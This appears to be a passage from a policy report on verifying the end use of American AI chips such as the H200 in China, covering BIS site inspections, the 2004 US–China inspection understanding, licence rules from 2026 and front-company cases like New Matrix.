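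Asking to visit a site can reveal intelligence. Imagine an informant tells American officials that 500 H200s are in a warehouse in Suzhou. If BIS asks to visit only that warehouse, the operator may guess that someone has talked. BIS could ask to visit twenty other sites as well, but then most of its visits would be to sites it doesn't suspect. A right to choose sites at random would partly hide the tip, since BIS wouldn't have to explain any single request.

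If inspections went both ways, the United States would almost certainly exclude the classified computing facilities that its armed forces and intelligence agencies use, some of which American cloud companies run. Chinese inspectors would then be unable to check how the chips in those facilities were used, just as American inspectors would be at sites that China closed to them.

Washington also keeps some of its standards for judging AI models secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, national security agencies use a classified benchmark to decide when a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks makes it a "covered frontier model". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the secrecy to concern that the thresholds could reveal American cyber capabilities. If a chip agreement banned training models above some level of danger, both governments would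 need to see the threshold, so the agreement could not use the American benchmark unless Washington declassified it.

Commercial data centres raise another difficulty, because the government does not own them. In 1998, Congress passed a law to let international inspectors into private plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant, and the President may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. Arms-control specialists criticised that exemption because other countries could claim the same right. Letting Chinese inspectors into American commercial data centres would probably require a similar law, and Congress would probably want a similar exemption.

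Access to customers' data would be even harder to arrange. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has prohibited or restricted commercial deals that would give China, or parties under its control, access to large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data. Like China's Data Security Law, these rules treat data held by private companies as a matter of national security.

### China's own demands on foreign buyers

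Beijing asks foreign buyers for much the same information it resists disclosing. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a separate licence for each sale of any of seven rare-earth elements. These include dysprosium and terbium, which go into the powerful magnets in electric vehicles and missiles. The applications must identify the end user and end use. Companies told the Financial Times in June 2025 that China's commerce ministry was asking for production details and confidential customer lists.

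The truce did not end these case-by-case licences, which were still in force in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Morrison Foerster compared the two governments' accounts and found that the White House expected China to issue general licences that would amount to "the de facto removal of controls". MOFCOM did not mention this.

Beijing did suspend the much broader rules it announced in October 2025. They covered five more rare earths, as well as goods that foreign companies made outside China with Chinese materials. A foreign company could have needed MOFCOM's permission to export a product in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. MOFCOM would have reviewed case by case any use in making advanced chips or in developing AI with potential military uses, so an American chip company might have had to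 answer nearly the same question that BIS asks buyers of the H200.

On November 9, 2026, one day before the suspension of China's new rare earth controls was due to lapse, MOFCOM extended it only to January 10, 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Beijing has separately suspended, until January 27, a 2024 measure that generally banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and required stricter end-user and end-use reviews for graphite. The same 2024 notice's ban on exporting dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes was never suspended, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

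To enforce China's export controls, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has to know who in the United States ends up with the goods. Under China's 2024 regulations on dual-use exports, if an importer or end user doesn't cooperate with a check in time, the ministry can put it on a "watch list" and make later purchases harder. The list is similar to the American Unverified List, which weakens any argument that such lists are illegitimate in principle.

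Unlike the US system, MOFCOM's relies mainly on documents that buyers submit, and China has no known programme of sending officers to American factories. Beijing could therefore accept detailed end-user statements for H200s but object to site visits without contradicting its own practice. It would find it harder to justify asking for a buyer's customer list in rare-earth applications while objecting to the same request in chip licences as intrusive.

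### What the 2026 AI talks covered

No public account of the three Trump–Xi meetings in 2026 mentions verifying the end use of chips. The presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They set up a dialogue on AI, but the governments' statements about it concern the risks of AI models, not the hardware.

In May, American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the presidents had discussed chips. The Fudan researchers report that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not a major topic. Trump first said that the issue hadn't come up, then that it had and that "something could happen". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a goal that doesn't require either government to inspect the other.

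China's foreign ministry formally announced the new dialogue on May 19, without saying what it would cover. Asia Society's analysts noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. The White House said Beijing had promised to address American concerns about rare earth shortages, but MOFCOM's summary didn't mention rare earths, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026).

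CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists eight results of the September meeting, including a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It says the next session would take place in November, but mentions no inspections or declarations of chips. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two presidents also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The Chinese list doesn't mention this and keeps the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

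After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), quotes Xi on preventing AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. It does not mention chips either, although MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule two days earlier.

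At the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side objected strongly to American chip controls and made its objection public, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing's 2026 summaries do not repeat the complaint. Beijing may have chosen to keep the subject in the trade talks, where it can bargain with rare earths. If so, chip verification is more likely to come up there than in the AI dialogue. The trade negotiators could settle a licence or a tariff without deciding what an inspector may see, and the officials who understand AI systems might not take part.

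## On-site checks in China under the 2004 understanding

In 2004, trade officials negotiated an arrangement for inspecting a wide range of licensed American goods in China. It has worked well in some years, but in others officers could hardly use it.

### From the 1998 summit to the 2004 letters

American officials spent more than 15 years trying to get China to accept end-use checks. The checks began after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. In October 2000, the Commerce Department announced the hundredth check and said most had been on high-performance computers, the nearest equivalent at the time to today's AI servers. The department praised China's cooperation, but its head of export enforcement, Amanda DeBusk, said the arrangement needed improvement.

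The disputes that followed were mainly about China's limits on how many checks it would allow each year and which goods officers could ask to see. *Export Controls* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared these limits with the rules elsewhere. Hong Kong and Russia did not require notice of a check. India had blocked some visits, but in May 2003 it opened every facility that American agents asked to see.

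In April 2004, China's vice minister of commerce and Kenneth Juster, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, exchanged letters setting out the End-Use Visit Understanding. The US government has classified the text. *The U.S.-China JCCT*, a US fact sheet from that month, says only that the understanding specifies procedures for visits and provides for consultation on other problems. The rest must be inferred from regulations and audits, and some of the audit findings are also classified.

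Each side expected to gain from the deal. According to the fact sheet, the deal would allow more high-technology exports to China. In October 2004, Juster reported that visits were taking place without "any resistance" and had found no diversions (*China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004). He also said that the United States could be more flexible about licences when a country gave it access, and less flexible when a country refused.

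### How a check works

The published sources describe roughly this sequence:

1. Before the sale, the Chinese importer asks MOFCOM for an End-User Statement. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), the statement names the importer, exporter, end user and end use. It also gives the description, quantity and value of the goods, and the importer signs and dates it.
2. After delivery, BIS analysts in the United States choose a shipment to check, using shipping records, licensing records and intelligence. The other departments that review licences can also request a check.
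3. American officials ask MOFCOM to arrange the visit. Since October 2007, MOFCOM has prohibited Chinese organisations from hosting foreign officials for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission.
4. An export control officer from the US embassy visits the company, accompanied by MOFCOM officials.
5. The officer inspects the goods, or records of what happened to them. BIS guidelines tell the officer to establish whether the whole shipment is there, whether the company is using it as the licence states, and whether its answers are evasive.
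6. BIS rates the check favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" covers cases in which the officer could not finish, for example because the company refused access.

The End-User Statement is also a condition for an inspection under the understanding's procedures. *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have required a statement for every licensed sale above $5,000, to make checks easier to carry out. BIS settled on the present threshold of $50,000, which a single server with eight H200s easily exceeds. Smuggled chips have no statement, so the understanding probably gives BIS no way to ask to see them.

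The time limits are secret, but one case shows that they exist. In a March 2006 review, which the Interagency Offices of Inspector General (2007) published, the Commerce Department's inspector general examined five Chinese licences that required a check. BIS staff had recorded the requirement in the wrong place, and the shipping documents for three of the licences then reached the enforcement analysts too late for them to request a visit under the understanding. BIS therefore appears to have a fixed period after shipment in which to request one.

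The same review called some of the understanding's terms "somewhat restrictive" and said China had periodically slowed its cooperation since 2004. Pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications were not happening on time. BIS had one export control officer in Beijing, whose posting was due to end that December, and it had no pool of Mandarin-speaking agents to choose a successor from.

GAO noted that American officers may not conduct investigations during these checks abroad, so once they are inside, they depend on what the company agrees to show them.

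### What the early checks could establish

GAO's 2004 report found that few licences for "countries of concern" led to a check. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department approved 26,340 licences worldwide, including 7,680 for these countries, of which 2,644 were for China. Officials completed checks on 428 of the 7,680, or about 6%. GAO did not count checks in other countries, so the share of all licences checked is unknown.

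Officials rated 82% of the 428 checks favourable, sometimes on little evidence. In 62 of the favourable cases, no agent had seen the goods. In 104 of the 428 checks, agents went to the importer's office instead of the end user's, and they still rated 57 of those visits favourable.

Of 25 companies that GAO contacted in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, nine said officials had not raised the licence conditions, and only five had a copy of them. An American exporter had to tell its customer about the conditions but did not have to do so in writing.

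GAO also surveyed the 35 agents who had taken part in checks, and 26 replied. About two-thirds said it was easy to check compliance for digital computers, but about three-quarters did not find it easy for information systems, including software. Inspectors would face the same difficulty at an AI data centre.

Better preparation helped in at least one case. In February 2003, engineers from the Commerce and Defense Departments spent a day learning about the chip-making tools covered by one licence. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had complied with the licence's conditions.

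The Commerce Department accepted most of GAO's recommendations but said GAO had exaggerated how much the checks were meant to achieve. GAO replied that the department's own guidance called the checks the first line of defence after export. The checks may deter some cheating, but Commerce officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had started with a check.

By 2008 GAO could report less about checks in China, because the Commerce Department would not let it publish how many had been carried out. The department argued that the figures would show violators which goods and countries it watched most closely, although similar figures had been public before. GAO did report that 903 of the 1,466 licences the department approved for chip-making equipment and materials for China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007 required a post-shipment verification. It described the number carried out only as "limited".

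### The trusted-buyer programme

In June 2007 BIS introduced the Validated End-User programme, which let approved companies in China receive certain goods without a separate licence for each sale. In exchange, a company had to disclose more than an ordinary buyer did. When applying, it told BIS which goods it wanted and where it would use them, and opened its ownership and compliance record to review. It also had to keep records and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Some companies might have order-tracking systems that would let officials verify their customer lists.

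A committee from several US departments had to approve each company unanimously, but could remove one by majority vote. It approved the first five in October 2007, before Washington and Beijing had agreed on how the reviews would work. That month, MOFCOM prohibited companies from hosting foreign officials without permission. China also asked the United States not to approve any more companies until the two sides had settled the terms.

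MOFCOM was willing to accept reviews under either the 2004 understanding or a new agreement. But the understanding required End-User Statements, which the programme was supposed to make unnecessary. In April 2008 the Commerce Department asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. An official at one company said that some of its suppliers had kept using ordinary licences to avoid the extra paperwork. By June, only one of the three companies approved for chip-making equipment or materials had received any of these goods through the programme.

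GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until the department had an agreement and procedures for the reviews. The department disagreed, arguing that the 2004 understanding already allowed inspections. In March of that year, its officer in Beijing had told GAO that she knew of no procedures for conducting the reviews.

MOFCOM accepted site visits in early 2009, more than 18 months after the programme began. According to China Business Review's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, MOFCOM insisted on arranging and supervising the audits. BIS approved another company that April, but no audit appeared to have taken place by the time the article went to press later that year. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a US research group, criticised the programme, alleging that two of the first five companies had ties to the Chinese military.

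Every approved company had promised to admit American officials, but the promise had little value until MOFCOM agreed. Tencent or Alibaba could make a similar promise under a chip licence today and be unable to keep it without MOFCOM's agreement.

### The October 2022 policy

By autumn 2022, China had not allowed any end-use checks for more than two years. That November, Che's *Tech war* cited sources who said visits had often been refused or postponed because of Covid-19 controls or scheduling conflicts.

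On October 7, 2022, the day it restricted AI chip exports to China, BIS made it possible to move a company from the Unverified List to the Entity List if obstruction by the company's government kept BIS from completing a check within 60 days. A Chinese company could now lose most of its access to American technology because of delays by MOFCOM. BIS added 31 entities to the Unverified List the same day, including Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of memory chips.

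Within weeks, companies were asking American officials for checks, Che's sources said, and a BIS officer from the embassy was due to visit Wuhan, where Yangtze Memory is based. In December Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that MOFCOM had been "more forthcoming". He said he had seen such changes of attitude before and would wait to see whether this one lasted, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*.

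The number of checks rose quickly. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reported more than 90 in the first seven months, and its *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reported more than 130 in the first year. Both figures are minimums, but they suggest that checks slowed from about 13 a month to about eight, perhaps because BIS had cleared a backlog.

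In August 2023, BIS removed 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified List after completing checks on them. Later that month, the two governments set up a group to exchange information on export enforcement. At its first meeting, American officials explained how they expected end-use checks to work, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China*. During Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit, China also asked the United States to relax its technology restrictions, and she refused.

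### Whether pressure or mutual interest explains the change

American officials credited the threat of the Entity List, and the timing supports them. But they had devised the policy, so they had an interest in showing that it worked. Another possible explanation is the end of China's Covid lockdowns. In September 2024 Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, said China had been more helpful since the lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024).

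Companies were already contacting American officials in November 2022, before China dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December, so the end of the lockdowns cannot explain how the change began. Easier travel probably did help BIS carry out so many checks in 2023.

The same policy did not have this result in Russia. Within a year, BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russian companies had little access left to lose. The threat worked in China because Chinese companies still depended on American goods.

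A shared interest in trade also helped in 2004, without an explicit threat. India made a similar bargain that year, agreeing to prevent diversion of American technology in return for easier licensing for its space programme and some nuclear power plants.

If this explanation is right, the threat should be weaker for AI chips in late 2026, when few further deliveries are expected. But many Chinese companies also buy other American goods, and a listing would put those purchases at risk.

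### Where cooperation stands in 2026

The newest published counts of on-site checks come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). They combine mainland China and Hong Kong and include some checks that BIS selected but never carried out.

| Fiscal year, ending in September | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications |
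|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

Since China allowed no checks for the two years before October 2022, nearly all the checks completed in fiscal 2021 and 2022 must have been in Hong Kong. The number almost quadrupled in the first year of the new policy, then fell by 27%. China may have cooperated less, or BIS may have chosen fewer shipments to check. Over the five years, BIS selected about one in every 14,600 exports, but this ratio understates its coverage because most American exports to China need no licence.

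Some of the failures were on the American side. The auditors found that BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open in its tracking system. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not added the Chinese parties to the watch list that BIS uses to screen licence applications. The auditors blamed weak supervision at BIS, whose managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. BIS accepted the recommendations for closer monitoring.

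The auditors did not publish how many checks ended in a refusal. The figures also stop before the H200 sales began, so they cannot show whether an American officer has inspected any of those chips in China. The Congressional Research Service has warned that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users, which suggests that cooperation remains uneven.

China still treats unauthorised visits as an offence. On June 24, 2026, MOFCOM published new rules on reporting violations of its export controls on strategic minerals, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. A TIMEWELL summary, apparently of the same rules, lists accepting a foreign government's verification visit without permission as a reportable violation. The rules do not cover chips, but they would give a Chinese company another reason to wait for MOFCOM's approval.

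BIS may also have too few officers for regular visits to data centres. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* says BIS has export control officers in seven overseas locations, but not how many are in China. The 174 checks in fiscal 2024 covered every kind of product and were far fewer than the 5,000 a year that ChinaTalk estimates for chips alone.

### Terms for visiting a chip data centre

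The 2004 understanding could provide the basis for visits to data centres that use advanced chips, but its known procedures are better suited to checking a large machine tool than a rack of servers.

MOFCOM has to arrange each visit, so the company can learn of it in time to bring back missing servers. The 2022 policy allows 60 days, which is far too long to prevent this, because the policy was meant to end years of refusals. MOFCOM could instead approve visits to every site when it issues the End-User Statement and keep officials on call to accompany the inspectors. BIS would then name the site a day or less before arriving. Beijing would give up its power to delay visits, which it may find harder to accept than the visits themselves.

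Officers would need to see the chips at the data centre, since records or a meeting at the importer's office would not show whether the chips were there. The licence would have to give each building's address, and the company would have to show where the licensed servers stood, though it could screen off other equipment up to an agreed limit. Officers would also need help from someone who knows AI servers, as they had from the engineers in 2003. MOFCOM would therefore have to admit specialists as well as embassy staff, and would probably want their names beforehand.

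**Serial numbers.** GAO's description of the End-User Statement mentions the quantity of goods but no serial numbers. An officer who knows only the quantity can't tell a licensed H200 from a smuggled one substituted for it. The exporter could give BIS and MOFCOM the serial numbers of every chip and server in a shipment, and the end user could add each server's location and a record of repairs. To read a chip's serial number, an officer usually has to open the server or display the number on a screen. Opening the server interrupts the customer's work, but the operator could falsify the number on the screen. The officer could open a small random sample of servers and use the screen for the rest.

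The two sides would also have to agree on how to treat a serial number that doesn't match. In GAO's 2004 account, a mismatch could make a check inconclusive. That is a reasonable starting point if the company has a few days to produce its repair record. If the company can't explain the mismatch, BIS should be able to treat the chip as missing.

A post-shipment verification applies to a particular shipment, and BIS apparently has to request it within a set period. Chips can stay in use for years, and a company could move them the day after an inspection. The right to visit would therefore have to last as long as the company kept the chips, and the company would have to report any it sold, moved or scrapped. The Validated End-User programme is a closer model, because its approvals had no expiry date and BIS could request further reviews.

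Beijing would probably want an annual limit on visits, as it did before 2004. BIS could accept a limit if it alone chose the sites and could return to the same site within the year. If it could not return, a company that had just passed an inspection would know it would not be inspected again that year.

Both governments would also have to show the terms to the companies being checked. As long as the text of the 2004 understanding is classified, a data-centre manager in Hangzhou cannot look up what an American officer is entitled to see, and has good reason to refuse anything the MOFCOM official present has not expressly approved.

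## Establishing who the buyer and the real user are

A site visit relies on a name and an address that BIS received months earlier. If the named company is a front, an officer can account for every chip and still approve the wrong user. Identification therefore has to begin before the sale. The American seller runs a know-your-customer check on the Chinese company that wants the chips, and if that company rents out computing power, it has to run the same kind of check on its own customers.

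### What the January 2026 policy requires

The current terms come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on January 15. It covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

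To have an application considered case by case, the exporter must certify several things about the buyer and its customers:

- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no party to the sale is on the Entity List.
- Nobody in those categories will get remote access to the chips.
- The final recipient has described its know-your-customer procedures, and the exporter has passed the description to BIS.
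- The exporter has listed every intended cloud customer that is located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- A recipient that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
- The exporter has described the recipient's physical security.

The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay American orders. For each chip model, the total processing power it ships to China can be at most half of what it has shipped to American customers.

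An independent American laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export. The lab chooses a sample from the batch and checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can disqualify it at any time for any reason. BIS described the tests in its announcement as verifying "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance measurements. The difference may matter to Beijing, which already suspects tampering.

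Washington learns nothing about the buyer from the tests. They could help later inspections if the lab recorded every chip's serial number, but the rule doesn't require this.

### From application to delivery

Most of the information about the buyer starts in China and reaches BIS through the seller.

| Stage | Information | Who has it first | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the application | The buyer's identity, owners and intended use | Chinese buyer | Seller, and MOFCOM for its end-user statement |
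| Application | Screening procedures, site security, intended cloud customers | Chinese buyer | Seller, then BIS |
| Review | Intelligence and earlier licence records | US agencies | Normally nobody outside the government |
| Testing | Measured performance of a sample | American lab | Exporter, then BIS |
| Import | Beijing's decision on the buyer and quantity | Chinese authorities | Buyer |
| After delivery | Resale, new owners, new cloud customers | Chinese buyer | BIS, if the buyer or seller reports it |

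An application qualifies for case-by-case review by BIS if the exporter attaches the certification or commits to submitting it before export. Read literally, this rule allows BIS to approve a sale to a cloud company before it knows who will rent the chips. BIS has not published how often it does so.

The information can also go out of date. The recipient lists the cloud customers it intends to serve, but the rule sets no schedule for updating the list or reporting on use. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, and it can add reporting requirements to individual licences. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) suggests that exporters consider asking buyers for periodic certifications, which implies that the rule doesn't require them.

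A buyer that wants to transfer its chips to another company in China, for example by reselling them, needs a new licence, which BIS refuses by default.

### How Chinese buyers and authorities responded

The disclosure terms don't seem to have deterred many buyers. Exporters applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and they need the buyers' help to complete the certifications. This is weak evidence, though, because an exporter can apply first and supply the details later.

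MOFCOM and the large buyers do not appear to have publicly opposed the user lists or screening requirements. Beijing instead controlled the imports. In February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May, about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, had American licences, but Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

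Most of the licensed chips have had to stay in Hong Kong since deliveries began, and Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia says Beijing limits imports to favour Chinese chips. Disclosure may therefore have had little to do with the delay.

The delay before chips are installed makes it harder to identify who will use them. BIS can learn little about chips sitting in a Hong Kong warehouse from a description of a data centre's security and customers. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a company that later moves its own chips to the mainland may not need a new licence unless its existing licence specifies the site.

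### The empty-office case

On November 7, 2026, The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into AI servers. Its reporters visited the company's listed address, in an industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, and found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building directory didn't list New Matrix and the property managers had no record of it, according to Times of AI's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026).

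New Matrix was 17 months old. Chinese corporate records tied two of its main owners to companies connected with Wise Road and its founder, Li Bin. Wise Road is a private equity firm that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, notes that this is the analysts' inference, not a government finding. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

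The newspaper had reported a similar case in September. Maginfra, another approved company, had an office that appeared unused, and analysts linked the company to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. The November report also found that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. People familiar with the approvals said about two dozen Chinese companies could now buy or handle H200s.

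A BIS spokesman replied that the bureau carefully reviews all applications for national security risks, imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025, and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. As reported, he didn't explain how New Matrix passed the review. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. His statement doesn't address who owns New Matrix either.

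Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told a newspaper she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was "doing the due diligence needed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

### Who could have found the problem

Anyone in Beijing could have discovered the empty office by visiting it or asking the property managers. But a company can register at one address and work at another, so the empty office doesn't prove fraud. The address of the workshop where New Matrix planned to assemble the servers would have been more useful. New Matrix knew that address, and the exporter could have required it before applying. The January rule may not have required it, because the rule's physical security requirement applies to the final recipient, and an assembler usually passes its servers on to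 someone else.

The owners' links were in Chinese corporate records that reporters could read, and the Commerce Department had its reasons for listing Wise Road on file. BIS could have compared the two without Beijing's help. It approved New Matrix either without making that comparison or despite having made it.

BIS appears to have been in a hurry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Neither account connects this pressure to New Matrix.

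The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also have had no rule requiring it to refuse. The exporter's certification covers parties on the Entity List, and New Matrix itself was not reported to be on it. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) had suspended the Affiliates Rule until at least November 9, 2026. Even if it had been in force, that rule might not have applied, because the reported links don't establish that Wise Road owns half of New Matrix.

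To settle the matter, BIS would need to know who the owners were acting for. The owners know this, and Wise Road would too if it was involved.

### Why public records are not enough

A shareholder register shows who legally holds a company's shares, but someone else may control the company. Suppose Ms Chen is the registered owner of 60% of a server company. A blacklisted fund lent her the money to buy the shares, and she has privately agreed to vote as the fund wishes and hand over the shares on request. Neither the fund nor the agreement appears in the register.

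Records can also make an innocent company look suspicious. An investor may hold shares in dozens of businesses, so two companies that share an owner may have no other connection. A register can justify further questions about New Matrix, but answering them requires other evidence.

Military ties are harder still to establish, because defence contracts may be secret and American agencies use different tests. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), BIS approved sales to Tencent and other companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and some approved buyers were added to that list only after BIS had approved their licences. A buyer may therefore pass a check of the lists and fail the same check a few months later without having changed anything.

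Sometimes a buyer's public record is clear, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give it. ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that ZTE had permission to buy H200s by July 2026.

The Chinese government has better information than the public registers contain. Since November 2024, most Chinese companies have had to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to a system managed by the People's Bank of China. Government bodies and banks can consult it for their official duties, but the public can't. Companies report the information themselves, so a front company could file a false report with the Chinese government.

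### Whether sellers can check buyers alone

Some of this work doesn't need either government. A few reporters uncovered the problems at New Matrix with corporate records and a trip across Beijing. Nvidia has far more money than they do and stays in contact with its customers. It can refuse to sell until a buyer shows it the building, explains who owns the company and names the company's customers. A buyer that wants the chips badly enough will probably agree.

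American law also gives sellers a reason to investigate their buyers. Many of the restrictions depend on what an exporter knows, and Morgan Lewis notes that knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" of a violation. A signed promise from the buyer is therefore a poor defence if other evidence, such as an empty office or an owner connected to a blacklisted fund, suggests that the promise is false.

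A seller has a financial reason to approve a buyer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says the licence records it released include requests by Nvidia to rely on possible smuggling fronts to supply Chinese companies. The committee doesn't claim to have proved that they were fronts, but the allegation shows why Washington can't accept the seller's judgement without checking it.

Sellers also lack legal powers and access to intelligence. Nvidia can't compel a shareholder to reveal a private agreement, and it can't consult China's beneficial-owner system as a Chinese government body can. If it hires investigators, they could be detained, as Mintz Group staff were in 2023. US agencies may have intelligence that a buyer works for the military but be unable to share it with Nvidia. Sellers can reject obvious fronts, which would have been a real improvement in 2026, but they can't reliably identify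 a well-prepared one.

### When the user never owns the chip

A cloud customer can use chips without moving them. It opens an account, sends its program and data over the internet, runs the program on the provider's chips and downloads the result, which may be a trained model. The provider can see the account name, the payments, the network address and how many chips the customer uses, but it may not know who is behind the account.

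Suppose the internet company in Hangzhou rents 200 of its licensed H200s to a start-up in Chengdu, and the start-up sells the computing time to a military radar institute. The list that the exporter gave BIS includes the start-up, but it includes the institute only if the Hangzhou company asked the start-up about its customers and got a truthful answer.

The January rule requires a great deal of information about such customers. Nearly all of a Chinese cloud company's customers are in China, so its list of intended remote users would include most of its customers. The rule sets no minimum, so the company would have to list a student who rents one chip for an hour as well as a business that rents ten thousand for a month. A list that long would be commercially sensitive and out of date almost immediately.

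The provision on models is also hard to apply. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would stop a cloud provider from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, because the provider can't name everyone who will download it. The rule also forbids giving a prohibited party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips, so a company that runs a public chatbot would have to keep out employees of every business on the Entity List.

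### Chinese parent companies and data centres abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips outside China, by buying them through foreign subsidiaries or by renting them. Since November 2023, the US government has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, even if the company itself is in Malaysia.

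This requirement became less clear in 2025. That January, the Biden administration moved it into a new worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and some exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies had used the confusion to obtain Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

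The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on May 31, 2026, confirmed that the 2023 license requirement still applied. It let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had until further notice. BIS's default is to refuse licenses for new sales of H200s to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

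The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide significant amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this includes companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so a Chinese business can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

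Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt, so a data centre may need to know what its Chinese customers do with the chips as well as who they are. The US government may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

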